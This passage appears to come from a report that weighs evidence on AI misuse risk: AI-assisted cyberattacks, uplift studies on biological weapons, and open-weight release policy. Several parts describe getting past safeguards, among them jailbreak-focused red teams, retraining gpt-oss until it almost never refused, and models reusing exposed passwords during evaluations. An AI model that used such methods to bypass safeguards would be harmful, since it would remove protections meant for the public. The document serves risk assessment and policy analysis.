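The example assumes that nobody notices the search. The officials pointed out that these tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future versions might be stealthier. If defenders stopped nine in ten of the agent's break-ins, the attacker would still manage two a month, 40 times the original rate.

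The officials added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. That advice is useful to any single organisation, but it is little guide to the total harm, because many organisations had been relying on nobody looking for their weaknesses. The officials wrote that a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also used mostly basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, when they accidentally reached real systems during security evaluations, as Martin reported in September.

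The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) a week after the officials' post. It does not reverse the earlier post, because the two are about different models. The November post describes what criminals were using at the time, while the December post responds to the laboratory test of OpenAI's newest models, which the NCSC called "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

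### How good is the evidence for a rise?

The NCSC did not publish a count, so it is unclear how large a change "marked" describes. Officials had also been warning about AI for months, and organisations that expect AI attacks are more likely to recognise and report them. On 3 November, three weeks before the post, Martin wrote that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both reports can be accurate if attackers were switching to AI faster than the total number of attacks was growing.

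Figures from Japan come closer to measuring the total. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, the total for October would be about 1,600, at least eight times that of a spring month. The count includes every such breach, whether or not anyone suspected AI, so better recognition of AI attacks cannot explain the increase. For the same reason, the count is weak evidence that AI caused it. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this is unconfirmed. Sixteen days is also a short period, and a single break-in at a supplier with hundreds of customers could lead to hundreds of reports.

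On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). Campaigns that target power stations or hospitals don't necessarily get into them, and such warnings are meant to make operators act, not to measure the problem. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security companies blame AI for more attacks than they can handle, while others disagree. These companies see many attacks firsthand, but they also sell protection against them.

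The British, Japanese and American reports all date the change to roughly September or October 2026, and they come from agencies that collect different information. Attacks therefore probably did increase, and AI was probably part of the reason, but the size of its contribution is unknown. Japan's regulator could narrow it down by grouping reports of the same break-in and sorting them by the date of the attack.

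## Chatbots and biological weapons

Biological attacks are extremely rare, unlike cyberattacks, which are frequent enough for agencies to count. The Global Terrorism Database lists 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 of them (about one in 5,800) used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites these figures as a sign of how hard such attacks are. However, one attack with a contagious disease could kill more people than all the others combined.

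The evidence on whether chatbots have made biological weapons easier to build comes from experts' forecasts and from experiments in which people try related tasks with and without AI. Counts of past attacks provide almost no evidence either way. Most of the forecasts and experiments concern novices, because the main fear is that a chatbot could replace years of training.

### Two studies from early 2024

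Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers and plan a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot from summer 2023, each a different one. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight experts then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) on its biology and its logistics, and RAND combined the two scores so that a plan weak in either scored low overall.

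The plans averaged 3.52 points without a chatbot and 3.30 with one. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards. The make-up of the teams also seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison, all with chatbots. Two of them knew little about biology or chatbots, and came last and third from last of the 15. The third specialised in getting around chatbots' safeguards and came first, but it did so mainly by reading published research. (It also skipped the final round of scoring, which had cost the other teams half a point on average.)

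OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had internet access, and OpenAI also gave a random half of each group GPT-4. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

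| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The table also can't show that experts benefit more than students, because the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students spent some of their time trying to get past the ordinary version's refusals.

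### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Researchers usually call a difference significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Luck can produce large differences between small groups, so a small study can easily miss a real effect. A study's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists.

If AI doubled the share of novices who can complete a task, from 5% to 10%, then in a study with 75 people in each group, about four would succeed without AI and seven or eight with it. That gap could easily arise by chance, and a study of this size would miss the doubling about four times in five. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to detect it with 80% probability.

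RAND's study could detect only changes of about one point or more on its nine-point scale. Its figures are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8, and a gain of 0.8 would have been a considerable improvement on plans that averaged 3.5. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusions that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But in their key findings, which more people will read, they state that planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots' capabilities as assistants.

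OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It measured a mild gain, but the trial could detect only very large effects, so OpenAI should not have ruled out a larger gain.

The "not significant" result also depended on OpenAI's statistical method. A researcher who makes many comparisons will probably find one that looks significant by chance, so OpenAI required stronger evidence for each. Five measures of five tasks in two groups make 50 comparisons, and the standard correction for that number lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1%. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

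The correction protects against false alarms, which makes sense when a company wants to prove that its drug works. But OpenAI pointed out that in a warning system, a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. Picking the most striking measure after seeing the results would be no better. A researcher can avoid both problems by naming one main measure in advance.

The two studies did not detect a large advantage from using the chatbots of 2023 for written planning. That narrow finding has held, but it did not justify the broader conclusion that chatbots added no risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) said that popular concerns were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". This was a defensible description of the evidence, but studies this small would probably have given the same result even if chatbots had been moderately helpful.

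### AI overtakes the virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, has 279 questions about practical laboratory problems. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out openly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't require images.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, recounts that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. This was more worrying than a high score on textbook biology because published instructions, though easy to find online, rarely explain why a particular experiment went wrong. A beginner would normally need an experienced colleague for that.

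The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records, conducted from December 2024 to February 2025, shortly before these results came out. It asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the test.

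That condition was hypothetical when the experts answered, but within months AI had met it or come close. AI beat 94% of individual virologists, which is slightly different from matching the best team. If the annual risk is 1.5%, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 14%, compared with 3% at the lower rate. Because such epidemics would be rare at either rate, the lack of one since the survey barely helps in choosing between them.

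### Safeguards without proof

The companies did not wait for better evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 because of biological concerns, according to the EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. In June OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach the company's high-risk level for biology, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI soon gave its ChatGPT Agent a "High" rating, which NTI's *Risky Business* explains as a belief that the product might meaningfully help novices. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit.)

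Both companies added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would provide serious help, though neither said it had shown that a novice could build a weapon with its model. Inconclusive results had been considered reassuring in 2024, but by 2025 they were a reason to add safeguards. The models had improved in between, and the companies had also changed how they responded to uncertainty. OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards.

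The stakes are the best argument for this policy. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helped them plan attacks. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which is equivalent to 12,000 extra deaths a year on average, or about $100 billion. If safeguards cost society $1 billion a year, including the honest research they obstruct, they would be worth having if there were more than a 1% chance that they prevented this rise. (The $1 billion is an invented figure.)

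The argument's weakness is that it can justify restrictions on almost any model, since no affordable study can rule out a small increase in a very rare disaster. GovAI's estimates also rest on expert opinion and historical comparisons, so the $100 billion figure could be far too high or too low. Safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another that lacks them, which is part of the dispute over downloadable weights.

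RAND's publications shifted in the same direction. The title of its 2025 paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, states nearly the opposite of the 2024 study's key findings. The paper is an opinion piece in a series of expert commentaries, so it did not replace the 2024 experiment.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

All the evidence so far came from written work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of people working at the laboratory bench. Earlier trials of this kind were short or had at most ten participants. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI,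 Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Participants worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

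| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI made no statistically significant difference on the main measure. The difference on the cell-growing task fell just short of significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These figures are more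 informative than the headline result but less trustworthy than a planned comparison, because the team designed the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised the completion rate by ten percentage points, the size GovAI considered, about 13 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks, but only four did. This comparison is rough because GovAI's scenario involved science graduates and a different virus. However, the trial could not rule out a doubling, so the companies' 2025 judgment that they could not exclude meaningful help has held.

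Five people completed the core tasks without AI. Active Site had given them a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed.

AI made a far bigger difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. AI models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices didn't get the most out of them.

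### Was hands-on skill the bottleneck?

The usual explanation for the gap between performance on screen and results in the laboratory is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice and can't easily get from text. If lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, even perfect written advice adds little. OpenAI had leaned towards this view in 2024, after learning that dangerous information was easier to find online than it expected. It reasoned that since bioterrorism was still rare, something other than information must be holding attackers back, such as a lack of expertise or laboratory access.

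Some of the Active Site results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show a technique. People who had AI came to think less of it over the eight weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Other results don't fit. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Far fewer people completed the DNA task, which begins with a problem they solve at a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them.

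In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations to find where the AI group had gone wrong on that task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right DNA, but many of them had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

| DNA task, people with AI | Number remaining |
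|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who began the lab work with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. On the original count, it would have been 12 of 56 (21%). More people failed because of wrong choices made beforehand than because of mistakes in the lab, and the models had often given wrong advice. If all 60 had started with the right plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who recognised good advice were likely to be more capable in the lab as well.

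Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible, but the 2025 trial showed that better answers on a test do not necessarily mean more success in the lab. The question can only be settled by repeating the trial with new models and new volunteers.

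*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. The cell-growing result lends this some support. But participants in the trial did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and any of these could stop an attacker who is good at the individual steps.

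### How the forecasters reacted

While the trial was still under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median answers. (*Superforecasters* are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.)

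| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters' prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts despite knowing the work best, though only 17 of them took part. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The forecasters as a whole also overestimated the effect of AI, expecting it to more than double the success rate, so the alarm about novices using mid-2025 models was exaggerated on this point.

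When 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said the chance would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. They did not expect such a result soon; their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

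The earlier survey's experts had said that the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched top virologists on the test. The second survey took place after o3 had beaten most virologists, yet its median starting estimate was 0.3%. The surveys had different participants, and the second question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the lower figure is a reason not to quote 1.5% as the experts' estimate of the present risk. Parry and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate forecasters of the trial gave similar risk estimates, which suggests that people disagree about the risk mostly because they disagree about other things, such as how many people want to attempt an attack.

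### What later models add

Trials of novices are weak evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists, who can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. In 2026 Anthropic tested biologists with PhDs on planning tasks. Those with AI scored 64%, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, and this time the difference was statistically significant. None of the plans was fully workable. There is therefore better evidence that AI helps experts than that it helps novices with lab work, but there are far fewer experts, and they need less help.

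In November 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on more than giving advice. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's account of a simulation in which the model had to plan and run several weeks of harmless laboratory work by itself, operating the instruments and recovering from its own mistakes. If a model could do this with real equipment, its user might not need manual laboratory skill. OpenAI says it does not yet know what score on this test should cause concern. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced laboratory, which few attackers would have.

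OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemics to test whether a version of the model without safeguards would suggest new kinds of biological threat. They used short, open-ended requests, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, and judged the model weak at combining known ideas into something new. This result is mildly reassuring about new threats, but it isn't evidence about help with known ones, which the novice and expert trials mostly tested.

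There is also some evidence from actual use. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for research that the company found concerning (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). That these users were scientists again suggests that testing only novices is a mistake. But research that could contribute to a weapon often has an innocent purpose too, and it's impossible to tell from five cases how much Claude added to what these scientists could have done anyway.

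The evidence does not settle whether chatbots have made a biological attack more likely. Researchers have measured real help with written work and perhaps a little help with laboratory work, but nobody knows how much either changes the chance that somebody attempts an attack and succeeds. The most useful next study would give 2026 models to both novices and trained biologists in a real laboratory, with several hundred people in each group if success rates stay this low.

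### A danger the designers had not considered

All of these studies began with a danger that people already feared. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described one in their own work that they said had not occurred to them before. They used AI to design medicines, and their software normally avoided toxic molecules. When a conference asked them to speak about the misuse of such technology, they made the software look for toxic molecules instead. It proposed 40,000 in six hours, a figure that MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) still uses to illustrate the danger.

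The threat here was chemical, and the software was not a chatbot. The count of 40,000 molecules is a poor measure of added harm, because someone would still have to make one of them and use it. The same article notes that many scientists think existing controls are adequate.

The case does show how a risk assessment can fail at its first step, identifying the possible misuse. The software's designers were specialists who thought about toxicity every day, but only as something to avoid. If someone had asked them in 2021 how much their software added to the risk of chemical weapons, they could have answered "nothing" in good faith, without running any tests.

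## Releasing model weights

The safeguards that companies added to their chatbots in 2025 work only while a company runs the model on its own computers. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, the company cannot see what people ask the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Defenders of publishing weights usually argue that wrongdoers could get much the same help from older tools, web search or another company's model.

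### Two verdicts from February 2024

Kapoor and colleagues examined this defence by applying their six-step framework to two kinds of misuse of open models. They judged that open models added little risk from automated discovery of software flaws but considerable risk from altered sexual images. They called both analyses preliminary.

Their first verdict rested partly on the tools attackers already had. *Fuzzing* programs, which feed software strange inputs until something breaks, had been finding flaws for years, and Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security, was free. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. Dark-web sellers advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these ran on open models. Keeping a model closed would not clearly have helped, because defenders search for flaws too, and a company monitoring its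 customers may not be able to tell defenders from attackers. Defenders could also use open models, and researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzing tool.

The verdict rested on three stated assumptions: that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

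For sexual images, the evidence suggested that open models did add risk. People could adapt an open image model to show a particular person, and once someone shared the adapted version, non-experts could use it much more easily than Photoshop. Companies with closed models could block such requests, but users of open models could easily get around any block. Several cases with clear victims had already occurred. Many of the models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally too late to stop them spreading, though hosting sites could still remove versions made specially for sexual fakes. They assumed that people would keep misusing the models already released, however safe later ones became.

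The two judgments differ mainly because of what defenders can do. A software company that finds a flaw first can repair it, leaving nothing for an attacker's copy of the model to find. Nobody can make a similar repair to a photograph that is already public.

The judgment about sexual images held, and the later growth of undressing sites and analysts' counts of abusive images fit it well. The Grok episode complicates only the comparison with closed models. A company can block requests for such images on a model it hosts, but xAI at first largely did not.

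The judgment about software flaws no longer holds. It covered open models as a class, unlike OpenAI's 2021 judgment of Codex, which concerned one model, and open models have since changed. The first assumption held in part. In 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest flaw-finding model to defenders before the public. But the criminals behind that autumn's attacks did not need the best tools, and used cheap open models or commercial ones. The second assumption was too hopeful, since many victims had left known weaknesses unrepaired. The third is still in dispute, because attackers and defenders have both gained a great deal.

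This score depends on the baseline. Open models now clearly give attackers more than Metasploit and fuzzing do, but it is unclear how much risk they add beyond closed models, because some of the same criminals also used closed models. Most of the autumn attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, so they are only indirect evidence about the discovery of new flaws.

### The US government decides to watch

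Five months after these judgments, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the president on open weights. Many of the 332 public comments it had received, including those from Meta, Microsoft and GitHub, urged it to focus on marginal risk.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act if a model crossed one. It also proposed tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during that time, because nobody can remove an ability from open models once they have it.

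NTIA called the added risk of hacking "unclear", and this has held as a description of the evidence. The agency went further on biological and chemical weapons, stating that no model at the time offered any advantage over the internet. That claim was too strong, because the small studies done by then could not have detected a moderate advantage.

The conclusion also left out sexual fakes, including images of children, which were the harm with the best evidence. The president's order had asked about models with tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA set its cut-off at 10 billion, though it acknowledged that people were making these fakes with models well below that size. A size limit that made sense in 2023 was already a poor guide to ability in 2024, when NTIA noted that an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on several tests.

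NTIA acknowledged that its own advice had a difficulty, because most research examines models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model's release might arrive only after the release. The agency added that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

### How small steps add up

NTIA counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it exceeded three others: the risk from closed weights, the risk from smaller models and non-AI technology, and the risk from weights already published. The last comparison makes sense for a government deciding what to restrict, since restricting a new model does nothing about the old ones. But it also allows *baseline drift*, the "boiling frog" problem, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

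Suppose criminals using open models carry out 10 serious attacks a year. Four developers each publish one model a year, at three-month intervals. Each developer compares its model with the best open model available, and publishes if the new one would raise the number of attacks by no more than 25%. Each model raises it by 20%.

| Invented example | Attacks per year | Rise since previous release | Rise since the start |
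|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first release | 10 | – | – |
| After 1 release | 12 | 20% | 20% |
| After 4 releases (1 year) | 21 | 20% | 107% |
| After 8 releases (2 years) | 43 | 20% | 330% |
| After 12 releases (3 years) | 89 | 20% | 792% |

All 12 models pass the test, and attacks rise almost ninefold, although no developer has cheated or made a measurement error. If the developers had agreed at the start that attacks must not more than double, the fourth model would have failed.

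NTIA warned readers not to conclude from its definition that distributing another unsafe open model is wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. The larger model could run on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that attackers could not train the larger model up to its "High" danger level in biology or hacking (an absolute test), and that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology (a marginal test).

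Developers of open models had usually estimated the danger by reporting how often the released version refused harmful requests. That is little use when anyone can remove the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore played the attacker. They assumed a skilled team with millions of dollars' worth of computing time, though not enough skill or money to build such a model from scratch. The work had three parts:

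- They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused.
- They trained it on biology problems with a web browser. Some of the problems were laboratory instructions into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
- They trained it on 264 exercises from hacking competitions, with a browser and standard security software.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

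The hacking training barely improved the model's performance. The model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the trained model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

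OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. The comparison with o3 is only mildly reassuring, because o3 had outscored most virologists on practical questions in their own fields. The comparison with other open models is more reassuring than it looks, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models and so probably overstated both gpt-oss's lead and the risk its release added. But this also means that nobody learned how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the best open model of the day, which one would need to know to track how the risk from open models changes over time.

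Random error can also hide drift. Some results were uncertain by several percentage points, so a model could be slightly ahead of its rivals and still appear level with them. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, to avoid a series of releases that makes open models highly dangerous without any single clear jump.

OpenAI also let outsiders review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine, including changes to the training and to a faulty biology test. But OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 working days, had the right to approve METR's account, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

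METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would call a model's biological capability "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to "High", or whether OpenAI changes them between releases.

The judgment that gpt-oss added little misuse risk has held so far. The open models that worried government testers in 2026 were stronger and came from other companies.

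### When a rival has already published

Withholding a model achieves little if wrongdoers can download one just as good. In the invented example, suppose one developer withholds the twelfth model and a competitor publishes an equally good one three months later. The delay prevents about four attacks, but it also leaves everyone else without a useful model for those three months, including hospitals that cannot send patients' records to an outside company and researchers who need to examine the weights. A developer could reasonably decide that the delay does more harm than good.

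Each of the 12 developers could reason this way and be right about its own model. The argument is therefore a reasonable guide for one company acting alone, but a poor one for an industry or a government that can influence all 12.

*Beyond the binary*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives an example of the problem. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections against biological misuse. By July, an updated version of DeepSeek R1, which anyone could download, had a higher combined score on general benchmarks. If the two models were equally good at the dangerous tasks, anyone who knew about DeepSeek could avoid Anthropic's safeguards by using R1 instead. But CFG points out that those benchmarks did not match Anthropic's own risk tests, which Anthropic had not published. A model that is better at mathematics and programming can still be worse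 at virology.

At least six large developers have safety policies that refer to what rivals have released, as the opening section described. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of the more careful. Under it, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

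The public announcement is the most valuable of these conditions because it lets outsiders challenge the claim that the rival's model is equivalent. The last condition is weak when the rival has published its weights, because users can remove that model's safeguards and almost any protection would be stronger. And if OpenAI measures the change in overall risk from the level the rival has just created, its baseline already includes the risk the rival added.

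### How far behind the open models are

These arguments depend on NTIA's runway, the time before an equally capable open model appears. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months.

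The delay between closed and open models has shortened, but rough figures suggest that the gap in ability has not, because closed models are also improving faster. At the doubling time of eight months that AISI estimated in late 2025, a delay of six to ten months means that closed models could handle hacking tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. At its later estimate of 4.7 months, a delay of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

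For defenders, though, the lag in months matters more than the factor, because it is the time they have to find and repair the flaws a new closed model can exploit before anyone can download an open model that matches it. The Decoder also reports that the open models were much cheaper to run and that their safeguards were easy to bypass.

British and American government agencies later tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a network. It reached step 17 on average, TechInformed reports, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model at hacking in June. The leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are longer and need more specialised knowledge, so the step counts understate how far Kimi K3 was behind. AISI still warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

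The Decoder also reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If he is right, keeping weights private protects less than it seems to, because a rival can become a customer and copy some of a model's abilities from its outputs.

### Campaigns on a home computer

The delay between closed and open models is measured between the best models of each kind. Many frauds require only a much weaker model, and the models capable of assisting them keep getting smaller. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND paper, examined test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year.

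Puri then estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He took the scale of each from a real case, broke the campaign into pieces of text, sound and imagery, and measured how much computing power a chip used to generate each piece. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than his highest estimates.

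This is good evidence that a shortage of computing power will not stop such campaigns, but not that they would succeed. Puri assumed models of under 30 billion parameters, and acknowledged that models this small have not been fully proven capable of the task. Computing power was also not the main obstacle in most of the original cases, since a disinformation campaign still has to find an audience and a fraudster still has to collect the money.

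Puri compared the campaigns with legitimate work, such as predicting protein shapes and training recommendation systems, and found that the legitimate work needed more computing power. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the criminals would therefore also stop that work. Restrictions on the largest open models might delay new dangers, but they would do nothing about these older ones.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

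One way to publish a model and still limit its misuse is to leave dangerous material out of its training. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks, and its new model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of the 90% it would otherwise have reached. The developer's previous model scored 30%. (The figures are invented.)

Whether this counts as a reduction depends on the baseline. The filtered model fails 20% of the time, twice as often as the unfiltered version, but it still scores more than two and a half times as high as the model people already had. Filtering removed only a sixth of the improvement over that earlier model.

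It may matter even less to an attacker who can try again. If a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, the filtered model succeeds at least once in two attempts 96% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model does in one.

Filtering the training data had little visible effect in OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. The company had removed about half the material from several of its biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as a similar model without that filtering. gpt-oss's failures at hacking came mostly from poor planning and poor use of tools. If a model fails at hacking because it lacks general competence, making it a better programmer and planner will also make it a better hacker, whatever its developer removes from the training data.

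Filtering dangerous material out of training data can still be worthwhile. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that recent studies found models trained on filtered data far more resistant to later harmful training than models with safeguards added afterwards. The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. Testing the model as released also cannot show how durable a reduction in dangerous capability is. That requires retraining the model on the dangerous material, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and testing it again.

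### When to test again

A comparison that was correct on the day of release can go out of date. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, addressed this in the same framework, published in November 2026. They proposed that developers test again, rather than simply rely on their earlier assessment, whenever there is a material change in a model's training data, later training, design, use of tools, abilities as an agent, or method of release. They also proposed that developers review from time to time whether the total growth in capability calls for a different threshold.

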